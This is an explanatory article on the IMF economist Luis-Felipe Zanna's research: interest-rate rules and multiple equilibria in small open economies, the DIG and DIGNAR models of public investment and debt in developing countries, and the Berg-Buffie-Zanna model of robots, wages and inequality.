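# Luis-Felipe Zanna: an economist's work on monetary rules, public investment and automation

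## Education, posts and early research on monetary policy

Luis-Felipe Zanna is a macroeconomist at the International Monetary Fund (IMF). He has worked on the rules central banks use to set interest rates, on public investment in poor countries and, with Andrew Berg and Edward Buffie, on how robots and artificial intelligence affect wages. Their work on automation drew attention because they used ordinary macroeconomic tools to reach the uncomfortable conclusion that automation raises output but widens inequality. Berg is an IMF economist who has served as a deputy director of its Institute for Capacity Development, which trains government officials. Buffie is a professor of economics at Indiana University Bloomington.

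According to the IMF's profile page *Luis-Felipe Zanna*, last updated on September 24, 2025, Zanna earned a bachelor's degree in civil engineering (1991) and a master's in economics (1995) at Universidad de Los Andes in Colombia, then a master's (2000) and a Ph.D. (2003) in economics at the University of Pennsylvania. By December 2003 Zanna was a staff economist in the Division of International Finance at the Federal Reserve Board, the governing body of the US central bank.

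Zanna probably moved to the IMF between 2005, when the Federal Reserve was still issuing Zanna's discussion papers, and 2009, when *PPP Exchange Rate Rules, Macroeconomic (In)stability, and Learning* (Zanna 2009) listed the IMF as Zanna's affiliation. No reliable source gives the exact date. In 2016 Zanna was a Senior Economist in the IMF's Research Department, and later joined the Institute for Capacity Development. The profile's opening sentence describes Zanna as Deputy Chief of the institute's Macro-Modeling and Monetary Division, but its "Current Position" entry reads Senior Economist in the institute's European and Middle Eastern Division. The second entry may be left over from an earlier post, but no later profile confirms this.

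### Some modeling terms

Zanna's research relies on general equilibrium models, in which households, firms and government interact and prices adjust until supply equals demand in every market. If a government taxes households to build a port, for example, such a model includes the port's cost and the traffic it brings. It also accounts for households buying less because of the tax, and for builders hiring workers away from other firms, which pushes up wages there.

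To get numerical results from such a model, an economist has to calibrate it, which means choosing its parameters from data, earlier estimates or judgment, without estimating the whole model statistically. Zanna (2003) did this for Canada in *Interest Rate Rules and Multiple Equilibria in the Small Open Economy*. Zanna set long-run inflation at 4.1 percent, the Canadian average between 1980 and 2002, and took labor's share of income in each of two sectors (0.56 and 0.51) from earlier studies. Zanna then set the cost of changing prices so that firms in one of those sectors change them about once a year.

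The steady state is the long-run position at which the model's economy settles after a change. In the Canadian example, steady-state inflation is 4.1 percent a year and the interest rate is 8.1 percent. The transition path is the economy's year-by-year course from one steady state to another, or back to the old one after a disturbance. Zanna disturbs the Canadian economy by assuming that people suddenly expect 4.6 percent inflation in part of the economy, then traces how interest rates, spending and prices move until inflation returns to 4.1 percent.

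The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input to production can replace another. A higher number means easier replacement, and infinity means perfect replacement. If wages rise by 10 percent relative to the cost of machines, a firm with an elasticity of 0.5 will use about 5 percent more machines per worker, and a firm with an elasticity of 2 about 20 percent more. Economists also use the elasticity to measure how easily consumers switch between goods. Zanna's main 2003 model sets it at 1, so households spend a fixed fraction of their budget on each type of good, whatever the prices. Zanna also tried 0.74 and 1.5 as a check.

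### Interest-rate rules in a small open economy

The 2003 paper grew out of a chapter of Zanna's dissertation, *Essays on international economics, monetary rules and multiple equilibria*. In the acknowledgments, Zanna credits Bill Dupor, Stephanie Schmitt-Grohé, Frank Schorfheide and Martín Uribe with guiding the work. Schmitt-Grohé and Uribe, with Jess Benhabib, had already shown that a central bank's interest-rate rule can leave an economy with more than one possible future, and Dupor had written on the same subject. Their models described closed economies, which do not trade with other countries. Zanna studied the same problem in a small open economy, one that trades but is too small to move world prices.

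An interest-rate rule is a formula by which a central bank sets its interest rate in response to inflation and other variables. In the best-known version, which the economist John Taylor proposed in 1993, the bank raises its rate by 1.5 percentage points for every extra point of inflation. Economists call a rule active if the bank raises its rate by more than one point for each extra point of inflation, and passive if it raises it by less. The threshold is one because spending depends on the real interest rate, which is the nominal rate minus expected inflation. If the bank raises the nominal rate by only 0.8 points for an extra point of inflation, the real rate falls by 0.2 points, and borrowing becomes cheaper just as inflation rises. The standard advice for closed economies was therefore to use an active rule, as Richard Clarida, Jordi Galí and Mark Gertler in particular had argued.

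Zanna's economy has two kinds of goods. Traded goods, such as wheat or cars, have a world price, and their price at home moves one for one with the exchange rate. Non-traded goods, such as haircuts, have prices that domestic firms set for themselves. These prices are sticky, since it costs a firm something to change its price at any pace other than the long-run inflation rate. Traded prices are fully flexible. Consumer price (CPI) inflation is then a weighted average,

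π = αε + (1 − α)πN,

where ε is the rate at which the currency depreciates, πN is inflation in non-traded goods, and α is the share of traded goods in consumption, which serves as the measure of openness.

The analysis depends mainly on two relationships. First, consumption of non-traded goods grows over time when the real interest rate, measured against non-traded inflation, is above its normal level and shrinks when it is below, because a high real rate rewards households for waiting to consume. Second, non-traded inflation depends on current demand and on all the demand that firms expect later, because firms raise prices now if they foresee above-normal sales.

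Suppose people expect higher non-traded inflation for no reason. If the central bank responds to non-traded inflation with a passive rule, it raises the nominal rate by less than the increase in expected inflation, so the real rate falls. Consumption must then decline over time toward its steady state, which means that consumption of non-traded goods first jumps above that level. Firms raise prices because demand is strong and will remain so for some time. This produces the inflation people expected, although technology and tastes have not changed. A somewhat larger or smaller initial expectation would also have been self-fulfilling, so the model has infinitely many equilibria.

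An active rule stops this loop at the start by raising the real interest rate. Consumption then has to grow toward its steady state, so it starts below that level. Firms facing weak demand cut prices, and the expected inflation does not occur.

To test this formally, Zanna approximates the model with linear equations near the steady state and counts the explosive directions, those in which the economy would keep moving away from that state. Two variables, non-traded inflation and non-traded consumption, can jump today. If both directions are explosive, only one starting point avoids an explosive path, so the equilibrium is unique. If one is stable, a line of starting points leads back to the steady state, and the model does not determine which of them the economy takes.

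#### Responding to the exchange rate

Another chapter of the dissertation deals with raising interest rates to slow a currency's fall, as countries often do in a currency crisis. The 2003 paper considers the corresponding case, a rule that responds only to currency depreciation. Zanna proves that such a rule always permits multiple equilibria, however strong the response.

This happens because expected non-traded inflation does not affect the nominal interest rate. Investors can hold domestic or foreign bonds, so the domestic rate must equal the foreign rate plus expected depreciation, apart from a small cost of adjusting foreign holdings. The central bank's rule also links the interest rate to depreciation. Together these two relations determine both quantities, and neither relation includes non-traded inflation. When people expect higher non-traded inflation, the real rate therefore falls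 by the full increase, and the loop works exactly as it does under a passive rule. A higher coefficient on depreciation does not help, because this expectation does not affect depreciation.

The result concerns a rule that responds to only one variable, and few central banks have ever followed such a rule. It matters because CPI inflation partly reflects currency depreciation.

#### Why openness matters

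Most central banks that target inflation target the consumer price index. For a rule that responds to CPI inflation with coefficient ρ, Zanna finds a unique equilibrium only if

1 < ρ < 1/α.

The lower limit is familiar from closed-economy models, but the upper limit is absent from them and falls as the economy becomes more open. With Taylor's coefficient of 1.5, a country no longer has a unique equilibrium once traded goods make up about two thirds of consumption.

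The model's own equations show where the upper limit comes from. Let expected non-traded inflation rise by one point. CPI inflation rises by 1 − α, and the bank raises its rate by ρ(1 − α). A higher domestic rate has to go with faster expected depreciation, which feeds back into the CPI with weight α, and the bank responds again. Each round is αρ times the size of the one before. If αρ is below one the rounds die out, and the real rate ends up changing by

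(ρ − 1)/(1 − αρ)

points. In an economy where traded goods are half of consumption, a coefficient of 1.5 gives a rise of 2 points, more than enough to choke off the expectation. If αρ is above one, the rounds would grow without end. The only depreciation rate that still satisfies both the rule and the bond market is a lower one, so the currency strengthens relative to its trend, CPI inflation falls, and the bank cuts. With a coefficient of 2.5 in the same economy the real rate drops by 6 points. A bank that looks very tough on inflation ends up feeding it.

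The Canadian calibration illustrates this case. Traded goods are half of consumption, so the limit is 2, and Zanna sets the coefficient just above it (2.1 in the text, 2.2 in the table of parameters). The expectation of 4.6 percent inflation is then self-fulfilling, even though textbooks would class the rule as active.

It is harder to say how many real countries exceed the limit. Airaudo and Zanna, in *Interest Rate Rules, Endogenous Cycles and Chaotic Dynamics in Open Economies* (2005), list an estimated coefficient of 2.24 for Canada and measure openness by imports, which were 31 percent of GDP. That share would put the limit at about 3.2, well above Canada's coefficient, but the coefficient would exceed the limit if the share were one half, as Zanna assumed in 2003. The true share is surely higher than 31 percent, because imports leave out the traded goods that a country makes for itself,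 but economists measure it in quite different ways, and the result for Canada depends on which they use. Zanna's narrower point still holds that an estimated coefficient above one does not by itself show that a central bank is stabilizing an open economy. Clarida, Galí and Gertler had interpreted their estimates that way in 1998.

#### The case for targeting non-traded inflation

Because the problem arises through the exchange rate, Zanna recommends that a central bank respond actively to inflation in non-traded goods, or at least to a measure of inflation that depreciation does not affect much. Under that rule, the equilibrium is unique at any degree of openness.

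Many governments that officially let their currencies float in fact resist depreciation, which Guillermo Calvo and Carmen Reinhart named "fear of floating". The paper shows that if the central bank responds to both CPI inflation and depreciation, the equilibrium is unique only if α times the inflation coefficient plus the depreciation coefficient is below one, and the sum of the two coefficients is above one. If traded goods make up half of consumption and the inflation coefficient is Taylor's 1.5, the equilibrium stops being unique once the bank adds more than a quarter of a point for each point of depreciation (Zanna's text has 0.33, which does not match the stated inequality). The bank can respond much more strongly to depreciation if it targets non-traded inflation instead of CPI inflation. The depreciation coefficient then need only be below one, as long as the two coefficients sum to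 more than one.

In the last chapter of his dissertation, Zanna estimated an interest-rate rule for the Colombian central bank from monthly data for July 1991 to February 2003. The estimates suggest that the bank responded actively to inflation and also responded to either the real exchange rate or nominal depreciation. The paper urges caution about this type of rule, but the estimates do not establish that Colombia suffered from self-fulfilling inflation.

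A central bank also permits multiple equilibria if it responds to forecasts that look too far ahead, whatever its coefficient. In the Canadian calibration, this happens when the average forecast horizon exceeds 0.24 years, or about three months, which is short by the standards of actual policy. A bank that responds actively to an average of past CPI inflation gets a unique equilibrium at any degree of openness. Smoothing, in which the bank also ties its rate to past interest rates, does not remove the upper limit of 1/α.

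This advice depends on which prices are sticky. Zanna explicitly places the sticky prices in the non-traded sector and compares his advice with earlier work by Kosuke Aoki and by Gregory Mankiw and Ricardo Reis, who also concluded that a central bank should watch the stickier prices. In *Learning About Which Measure of Inflation to Respond to*, Airaudo and Zanna (2005) similarly conclude that in a closed economy with one flexible-price good and one sticky-price good, the bank should respond to inflation in the sticky-price good. The reason for responding to non-traded inflation is therefore that non-traded prices are assumed to be sticky. If retail import prices were sticky too, the case for ignoring them would be weaker.

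Zanna tests part of this by supposing that traded goods need local services, such as transport and retailing, before anyone can consume them. Depreciation then passes only partly into shop prices. An active response to non-traded inflation still gives a unique equilibrium. Under a CPI rule, the risk of multiple equilibria falls, because they require a coefficient above 1/α but such a coefficient no longer guarantees them. The exact formula therefore applies only to the simplest version of the model, though the risk still rises with openness in the other versions.

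Zanna also assumes that people foresee the future perfectly and that the government always adjusts taxes or transfers to keep its debt sustainable. Without the second assumption, rules that permit many equilibria may permit only one. The paper does not rank the rules by welfare. It shows that a rule can allow fluctuations driven by expectations alone, but Zanna concedes that this does not show whether people would be worse off.

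#### Cycles, chaos and learning

The 2003 results describe only what happens close to the steady state. Zanna and Marco Airaudo then studied the whole range of possible paths, in a model where the nominal interest rate cannot fall below zero. They assume flexible prices in both sectors and an active rule that responds to expected CPI inflation. They find that such a rule can produce endless cycles, or chaotic movement that never repeats itself, without any outside shock. This becomes more likely the more open the economy is and the more fully the exchange rate passes into import prices. The location of the cycles depends on how money enters people's preferences. If holding more money makes consumption more enjoyable, the economy circles around a second steady state with extremely low interest rates; if it makes consumption less enjoyable, the economy circles around the central bank's own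 target. A suitable choice of coefficient in the rule can rule out the cycles, but not a slide into very low interest rates or runaway inflation. The paper appeared as a Federal Reserve discussion paper in 2005, became the first essay in Airaudo's doctoral dissertation, *Essays in international money and finance* (2006), and was published in the *Journal of Economic Dynamics and Control* in 2012.

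Zanna also studied how people could come to share the same groundless expectation under a different kind of policy, in which a government in a developing country adjusts the pace of devaluation to keep its exports competitive. The work began as a dissertation chapter, and Zanna (2004) developed it at the Federal Reserve in *PPP Rules, Macroeconomic (In)stability and Learning*. In the version that the *International Economic Review* published in 2009, Zanna shows that these policies, too, are likely to permit fluctuations driven by expectations alone. People can start with mistaken forecasts, revise them as data come in, and still arrive at the self-fulfilling equilibrium. Whether they do depends, once again, partly on how open the economy is.

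## Models of aid, public investment and debt in developing countries

Much of Zanna's work at the IMF went into models that explicitly link public investment to the growth that might repay the loans that pay for it. Buffie, Berg and colleagues (2012), in *Public Investment, Growth, and Debt Sustainability*, explain why it had become pressing to know whether poor countries could borrow to build roads and power plants and still repay their lenders. Debt relief had cut the external debt of the poorest countries by 90 percent, commercial lenders were offering them money again, and aid was not growing as donors had promised. The IMF and the World Bank assessed such borrowing with 20-year projections that generally lacked an explicit link between investment and growth.

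### Spending aid and absorbing it

In an earlier paper, *The Short-Run Macroeconomics of Aid Inflows*, Berg, Mirzoev, Portillo and Zanna (2010) studied aid that a country does not have to repay. When a donor gives a government dollars, the government usually sells them to the central bank for local currency, which it can spend at home. The economists call this "spending" the aid. The central bank decides separately whether to sell the dollars to people who want to buy foreign goods or to keep them as reserves. The country "absorbs" the aid only if the dollars pay for a larger trade deficit.

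If the government spends aid but the central bank keeps the aid dollars, the country gets no additional goods from abroad, and higher interest rates force households and firms to spend less. Something like this happened in Uganda in 2000–2004, when net aid rose by about 3 percent of GDP and public spending by 2.3 percent, but the central bank put most of the dollars into reserves. Real interest rates on Treasury bills rose by about two percentage points, and the currency lost value in real terms, although standard theory predicts that aid strengthens it. The model, calibrated to Uganda, reproduces both movements, at least if Ugandans cannot easily borrow and lend abroad. Uganda's export prices were also falling relative to its import prices, which probably explains some of the depreciation.

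### The DIG model

Buffie and Berg wrote the 2012 paper with Catherine Pattillo, Portillo and Zanna. It introduced the debt, investment and growth (DIG) model, a general equilibrium model of a small open economy. Like Zanna's 2003 model it has traded and non-traded goods, but it leaves out money and sticky prices because it looks some 20 years ahead. Output in each sector is

Y = A · G^ψ · K^α · L^(1 − α),

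where G is usable infrastructure, K is private capital such as factories, L is labor and A is productivity. Economists call this form Cobb-Douglas, and it implies an elasticity of substitution of 1 between the inputs. In the calibration for an average low-income country, ψ is 0.17.

Governments waste part of what they spend, so in the model only 60 cents of each dollar of public investment becomes usable infrastructure. Suppose a country that invests 6 percent of GDP a year permanently adds 3 percent of its initial GDP. This raises public investment by 50 percent and, in the long run, the stock of infrastructure by the same proportion. That alone raises output by about 7 percent (1.5 to the power 0.17). Better roads and steadier power also make factories more profitable, so firms build more of them until the return on private capital falls back to 10 percent. Private capital ends up 13 percent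 higher, which brings the total gain in output to about 13.5 percent.

The government recovers part of this through a value added tax (VAT) of 15 percent on consumption, and through user fees such as electricity tariffs. Consumption rises by 9.3 percent. If consumption is four fifths of GDP, which is a rough guess, the VAT brings in an extra 1.1 percent of initial GDP, against additional spending of 3 percent. Fees from the larger network cover some of the rest, but the VAT still has to rise permanently to 16.3 percent. The infrastructure returns 25 percent a year to the economy, but most of that gain goes to households and firms, so it does not fully pay for itself in the budget.

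The result is sensitive to the assumptions, as the long-run outcomes of three simulations by Buffie and colleagues show:

| | Base case | Favorable case | Unfavorable case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial annual return on infrastructure | 25% | 35% | 10% |
| Share of new spending that becomes usable | 60% | 100% | 20% |
| Share of running costs that users pay | 50% | 100% | 20% |
| VAT rate (initially 15%) | 16.3% | 12.3% | 18.7% |
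| Change in GDP | +13.5% | +34.3% | +2.5% |
| Change in consumption | +9.3% | +29.3% | −1.2% |

The favorable case also assumes that investment in the traded sector makes other firms there more productive.

### Getting through the transition

The transition is much less attractive than the steady state. In the main simulation, the increase in public investment is 5 percent of initial GDP in year 2 and 7 percent in years 3 and 4, then falls gradually to the permanent 3 percent. Grants and concessional loans at a zero real interest rate cover about half of the increase in the first eight years. If taxes cover the rest, the VAT rate reaches 18.9 percent in year 5. It is 18.8 percent in year 10, when loan repayment begins, and still above 18 percent in year 20.

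Private investment falls at first because the tax increases push up interest rates. By year 20 the country has about nine tenths of its additional infrastructure, but private capital is only 3.3 percent above its starting level. Buffie and colleagues consider such a steep tax increase implausible.

The obvious remedy is to borrow commercially and raise taxes later. The model allows this through a rule for the tax rate τ:

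τ = min{ceiling, τ₋₁ + 0.25(τ* − τ₋₁) + 0.02(d₋₁ − d*)}.

Here τ₋₁ is last year's tax rate, τ* is the rate that would close the whole budget gap, and d₋₁ − d* is how far debt exceeds its target, relative to GDP. Each year the government moves the tax rate a quarter of the way toward τ*, adds a little if debt is too high, and stops at a ceiling representing what voters will tolerate. New debt covers the remaining gap. Debt stabilizes if revenue catches up with interest payments in time; otherwise it grows without limit.

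In the base case, the VAT ceiling is 17 percent, rising to 19 percent in year 8, and commercial loans carry a real interest rate of 6 percent. The VAT takes 11 years to reach 19 percent, consumption does not fall in the early years, and growth eventually allows the government to pay off the commercial debt. Under the same plan, debt explodes if the government delays the tax increases or if only 20 cents of each new dollar becomes usable infrastructure. Debt also explodes if export prices suddenly and permanently fall 25 percent relative to import prices when debt is near its peak. The economy can survive a temporary fall, and additional concessional loans can keep debt stable after such a shock.

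Borrowing from the country's own residents works less well than borrowing abroad. The real interest rate starts at 10 percent, and because the loans bring in no foreign resources, the public works still displace private spending. The authors compare this to spending aid without absorbing it. Under the tax rule that worked with foreign loans, domestic debt explodes. To prevent this, the government has to raise taxes faster and keep the VAT at 19.5 percent for almost two decades.

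### Does waste reduce the gain from investment?

In *Some Misconceptions about Public Investment Efficiency and Growth* (Berg, Buffie et al., 2015), the DIG team and Andrea Presbitero argue that a country which wastes much of its investment budget need not gain less from enlarging it. They point out that a country which has always wasted money also has little infrastructure, and that an additional road is worth more where roads are scarce. The economist Lant Pritchett had argued in 2000 that such a country would gain less, and the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* took a similar view in October 2014.

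An example shows why the two effects cancel. Suppose output varies with usable infrastructure to the power 0.15, and two countries have the same history of spending, worth 100 after depreciation. One converts 80 percent of its spending into usable infrastructure, so its stock is 80. The other converts 40 percent, so its stock is 40. If each spends another 10, the first adds 8 and the second adds 4. Both stocks therefore grow by 10 percent, and output rises by about 1.4 percent in both countries.

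The result holds only if efficiency stays the same over time. If the second country turns 80 percent of its new spending into infrastructure, it adds 8 to its 40, and output rises by about 2.8 percent. If the first country's efficiency drops to 40 percent because it starts more projects than its officials can supervise, its output rises by only about 0.7 percent. The DIG simulation with explosive debt has a similar drop, from 60 percent efficiency in the past to 20 percent for new spending.

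The exact cancellation also depends on the Cobb-Douglas form. If the elasticity of substitution between public and private capital is below 1, scarcity matters more and the wasteful country gains more from the same spending. If the elasticity is above 1, the country gains less.

In *Public investment efficiency and growth*, a VoxEU column about the paper, the group compared an index of how well governments in 54 developing countries manage investment with an estimate of how strongly public capital raises output, and found no significant correlation. This fits the theory, but noisy estimates could also hide a real relationship. The group does not recommend that wasteful countries simply spend more, since the cost of finance and the risk of debt distress still matter. They suggest that money spent on making investment more efficient may earn a higher return than the investment itself.

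The DIG model does not make this correction by itself. The user enters the return on installed infrastructure directly, and the program adjusts ψ to match. An economist who gives an efficient country and a wasteful one the same return will therefore find that the efficient one gains more. The 2012 paper includes a warning about this in an appendix.

### Resource exporters, IMF country work and human capital

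Melina, Yang and Zanna (2015) extended the framework to countries that export oil, gas or minerals. Their model, DIGNAR (debt, investment, growth and natural resources), adds a resource sector and a fund in which the government saves revenue in good years. The government can draw on the fund to pay for investment until savings fall to a set minimum, after which it has to raise taxes, cut spending or borrow.

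Gurara, Melina and Zanna (2019), in *Some Policy Lessons from Country Applications of the DIG and DIGNAR Models*, count more than 65 applications of the models in seven years. One of the first was for Togo. In *As You Sow So Shall You Reap* (2012), Andrle, David, Zanna and colleagues found that a very large investment program there would help in the long run but require unrealistic tax increases. They also ran the model backwards to find what assumptions the official growth forecast required. Much of the forecast growth for 2008–2014 depended on productivity gains that public investment did not explain. In another country, the model showed that the official projections implied an unintended fall in exports, and staff corrected the projections.

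This kind of checking may be the models' most dependable use, because it only tests whether a forecast is internally consistent. Predictions of a gain's size depend much more on the calibration. For Botswana, IMF staff simulated a gradual rise in public investment together with reforms that raised efficiency from 60 to 80 percent and the return on public capital from 15 to 20 percent. The reforms added 1.2 percentage points a year to growth outside mining, but the simulation could not show whether Botswana would achieve them.

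The IMF later put a version for the Covid-19 pandemic, the *DIGNAR-19 Toolkit*, online for officials in finance ministries, debt agencies and central banks. Zanna co-wrote the user's guide, *DIGNAR-19 Toolkit Manual* (Aligishiev, Melina and Zanna, 2021).

Buffie and Zanna also studied investment in education, working with the Oxford economist Christopher Adam and others. *Public investment and human capital with segmented labour markets* (Buffie, Adam and colleagues, 2022) drops the assumption that wages adjust until everyone has work. They find that spending on education does much more for long-run development than spending on infrastructure, but its benefits take longer to arrive, so the best mix depends on how much a government values the future and the incomes of the poor. *Loss-of-Learning and the Post-Covid Recovery in Low-Income Countries* (Buffie, Adam and colleagues, 2022), published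 in the *Journal of Macroeconomics* in 2023, applies similar reasoning to the schooling that children missed in the pandemic. They conclude that without large and lasting outside finance, the lost learning would make the recovery weaker and more expensive than many forecasts suggested.

### How far to trust the numbers

Buffie and colleagues describe their calibration as a mixture of data and "guesstimates". They had no estimates of how quickly governments in low-income countries adjust taxes, although this speed affects whether debt explodes. Their base case is also fairly generous, assuming that 60 percent of spending becomes usable and that the return is 25 percent. Pritchett's estimates of the usable share for sub-Saharan Africa run from 8 to 49 percent. The median return on World Bank projects in the region is about 20 percent, though other studies report returns as high as 30 percent.

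In *Public Investment as an Engine of Growth*, Warner (2014) examined large, long-lasting investment drives in low-income countries. He found only a weak association with growth in the same year and little evidence of long-term benefits. Berg and Pattillo, who co-wrote the DIG paper, authorized Warner's study for distribution. His average across countries does not rule out good projects in some of them. The DIG model also produces disappointing results in its unfavorable case, and Warner's findings look more like that case than the base case. This is a reason to assume lower returns than in the base case unless a country has good evidence for higher ones.

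Gurara and colleagues anticipate the complaint that policymakers already knew the models' lessons, such as raising investment gradually and wasting less of it. They answer that the models quantify those lessons. The models do, but the results depend on the returns and efficiency rates that economists know least about.

The model also largely leaves out politics. A government that follows the tax rule raises the VAT by a quarter or more and keeps it high for years, regardless of election results. Households and firms foresee the whole path, except for occasional surprise shocks. The ceiling on taxes allows for resistance from voters, but the model has no default or debt restructuring. If debt explodes, the simulation shows that the plan is impossible but not what would happen to the country.

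### Ingredients shared with the robot model

Several parts of the DIG model reappear in the model of robots that Berg, Buffie and Zanna built later. Both have two kinds of capital. In the DIG model these are public infrastructure and private capital, and in the robot model they are robot capital and traditional capital. Both include workers who own no capital and spend all their income. In the DIG calibration these workers supply 60 percent of labor, and a tax increase reduces their consumption at once because they have no savings. Both models also have long transition paths, so people can wait decades for the steady-state gains.

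The models differ most in how the second kind of capital, infrastructure or robots, affects workers. Infrastructure makes labor more productive, and the Cobb-Douglas form fixes the labor share within each sector, so wages and output rise almost equally in the DIG base case, by about 13.5 percent. Robots can do people's work, so output can grow while the labor share falls.

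## The model of robots, growth and inequality, 2016 to 2018

Berg, Buffie and Zanna first described the robot model, without equations, in *Robots, Growth, and Inequality* (2016), an article in the September 2016 issue of the IMF magazine *Finance & Development*. They presented the full model at the Carnegie Rochester Conference on Public Policy in November 2017, with Douglas Hanley as discussant. The IMF issued *Should We Fear the Robot Revolution? (The Correct Answer is Yes)* (Berg, Buffie and Zanna 2018) as a working paper in May 2018. The *Journal of Monetary Economics* published the paper the same year, with Hanley's four-page *Comment* (2018) directly after it.

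### Robots as a second kind of capital

Macroeconomists had mostly modeled new technology as making an existing input more productive, so that one worker or one machine does the work of two. In those models inequality may widen, but wages rise for every type of worker. Berg and colleagues found this hard to reconcile with the experience of working-class people in many rich countries since 1980. They therefore divided capital into robot capital, which covers robots, artificial intelligence and related technology that can do the work of people, and traditional capital, which is the buildings and conventional machinery that people work with. For example, a robot that stocks shelves competes with human shelf stockers, but it also makes the warehouse more valuable.

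In the benchmark version output is

Q = F[K, V(L, bZ)],

where K is traditional capital, L is the fixed number of workers, Z is the stock of robots and b is their productivity. V stands for labor services, meaning all the work that people and robots do between them. One elasticity of substitution, σ2, measures how easily robots replace people within V. Another, σ1, measures how easily labor services and traditional capital replace each other. The economists assume that σ2 is much the larger.

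Their other main assumption is that capitalists do all the saving and workers own neither kind of capital. In 2012 Jeffrey Sachs and Laurence Kotlikoff had assumed that young workers do the saving. In their model automation cuts wages, lower wages cut investment, and the economy can shrink from one generation to the next. In Berg, Buffie and Zanna's model the economy grows because automation raises the incomes of the people who invest. This is also their answer to the objection that firms cannot sell more goods to people who earn less. The owners of capital buy the extra output, at first mostly to invest it.

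### Why wages fall and then recover

Suppose robots suddenly become more productive, before anyone has had time to build more of them. The wage equation in the 2018 paper can be rearranged as

ŵ = (1/σ2 − θK/σ1) · αZ · b̂,

where a circumflex marks a percentage change, w is the real wage, θK is traditional capital's share of production costs and αZ is the robots' share of the cost of labor services. Better robots add to the supply of labor services by αZ · b̂. To the extent that people and robots do different things, human work becomes more valuable, which is the term 1/σ2. But labor services as a whole are now more abundant relative to buildings and machinery, so each unit of them is worth less, which is the term θK/σ1. Wages fall at first if the second effect is larger, that is, if

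σ2 > σ1/θK.

With the paper's values of 0.5 for σ1 and 0.35 for θK, the threshold is about 1.43.

The paper's equations imply that, with σ2 = 2.5, a 10 percent rise in robot productivity lowers the wage by about 0.2 percent. The effect is small because robots initially account for 4 percent of all costs and about 6 percent of the cost of labor services.

Robots now yield a higher return, and so does the traditional capital that works with them. Investors therefore build more of both, although at first they may build more robots and less of everything else. The same equations imply that, in the long run, the number of robots grows by 17 percent and traditional capital by 1.6 percent. The extra robot work alone would lower the wage by 0.49 percent, but the extra traditional capital raises it by 1.15 percent, leaving it about 0.7 percent above its starting level.

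The recovery does not depend on these particular numbers. Competition keeps the price of output equal to its cost. In the steady state both kinds of capital again earn their normal return, but robot work is cheaper than before, so total cost can match the price only if the wage is higher.

### The main simulation

In the main simulation, σ2 is 2.5 and robot productivity triples, with nine tenths of the increase occurring in the first 15 years. Traditional capital shrinks by 4 percent over the first five years as investors switch to robots, and returns to its starting level only in year 14. Wages stay below their starting level for 20 years, much as in the 2016 article. In the long run, GDP rises by 71 percent and wages by 24 percent, while the labor share (workers' share of national income) falls from 61 to 44 percent.

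Berg and colleagues also add up each group's gains and losses over the whole transition path. Capitalists gain the equivalent of 23.7 percent of their initial consumption, and workers lose about 1 percent of theirs. Workers lose even though their wages end up much higher, because the increase comes late and the calculation discounts the future at 6 percent a year. If workers are more impatient, with a discount rate of 8 to 10 percent, they lose about 2 percent. The loss at 6 percent is small enough that a lower rate could turn it into a gain.

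To find out how much of the growth comes from traditional capital, the economists ran the model again with its quantity fixed. The long-run changes were:

| Elasticity between robots and people (σ2) | Rise in robot productivity | GDP | Wage | GDP, traditional capital fixed | Wage, traditional capital fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 200% | +71% | +24% | +21% | −11% |
| 5 | 50% | +47% | +8% | +12% | −9% |
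| 10 | 30% | +202% | +12% | +12% | −11% |

Wages never recover without new buildings and machinery. In the last row, output triples although robots become only 30 percent more productive. This happens because, at that elasticity, slightly better robots can take over a lot of human work, and each round of investment makes the next one profitable. The GDP and wage figures in that row imply a labor share of about 23 percent.

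### When robots replace people perfectly

If σ2 is infinite, meaning robots are perfect substitutes for workers, wages never recover. In an ordinary model, growth stops because investors can add machines but not people, so each new machine has fewer people to work with. Here investors can also add robots that do the work of people, so output grows forever. Human work never becomes scarce, and a worker earns only what it costs to rent a robot that does the same job. In the 2018 simulation of this case, the wage ends up permanently 13.4 percent lower, while capitalists' income grows without limit and the labor share approaches zero.

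In the 2016 article, Berg and colleagues call this an economic "singularity". They distinguish it from the technological kind, in which machines improve their own intelligence. For an economic singularity, machines only have to become good enough to compete with people, and ordinary investment then brings it about.

The permanent wage cut depends on more than perfect substitution. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of the theory, Trammell and Korinek (2023) conclude that full automation of production would robustly raise growth and lower the labor share, but that wages could rise or fall depending on returns to scale, the importance of natural resources and the direction of technical change.

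### Three variants

Many economists would object that robots cannot do everything, and David Autor of MIT had argued that automation makes the tasks left to people more valuable. In Model 2, some workers therefore do tasks that complement robots, and anyone can move into these tasks without retraining. The benefit is limited because displaced workers crowd into these tasks and push down pay there. With the main simulation's robots, and with traditional capital no easier to replace than in the benchmark, the low-wage phase lasts several years longer. In the long run, GDP rises by 45 percent and wages by 19 percent, while the labor share falls much less, to 58 percent.

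When the elasticity of substitution is very high, the variant gives nearly the same results as perfect substitution over a human lifetime. In a simulation with σ2 at 20 and robots only 20 percent more productive, the wage is still about 1 percent below its starting level after 283 years.

#### Robots that replace only low-skill workers

Model 3 produces the harshest results. It divides workers into low-skill and skilled groups, and workers cannot move between them. Robots replace low-skill workers and make skilled workers more productive. Skilled workers also save and own capital. In the simulations, robot productivity quadruples, a larger improvement than in the main run of the benchmark. The low-skill wage falls by 26 to 56 percent in the long run, depending on the elasticities, while the skilled wage rises by 56 to 157 percent. Low-skill workers' share of national income drops from 31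 percent to between 8 and 18 percent. GDP grows by 30 to 105 percent.

The threshold for an initial fall in the low-skill wage is also lower than in the benchmark. With σ1 at 0.5, it is about 0.77 instead of 1.43. Low-skill workers and robots supply a smaller part of the inputs to production, so an oversupply of their work lowers its value more.

Later investment may not reverse the loss for low-skilled workers. Cost must still equal price, but this now guarantees only that the average wage rises, and skilled wages can rise so much that low-skill wages fall. For plausible values of the other parameters, Berg and colleagues find that the low-skill wage stays permanently lower once σ2 exceeds a threshold between 1 and 2.1.

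The 2016 article gave a single result for this case, in which the low-skill wage falls 40 percent over 50 years and the group's share of income drops from 35 to 11 percent. The wage figure lies near the middle of the later range. This agreement shows that the result held under different parameters, but it is not independent confirmation, because both papers come from the same economists and use essentially the same model.

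"Unskilled" in the 2016 article means easily replaced by robots, not poorly educated. Berg and colleagues suggest that the safe workers may be those with creativity or empathy, and they assume, following Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, that robots could replace about half the labor force. But their 2018 calibration uses conventional data on skill, including the wage premium for a college degree. If artificial intelligence replaces well-paid graduates, the losing group would start with a larger share of income than it has in the model, and the simulated percentages would no longer apply.

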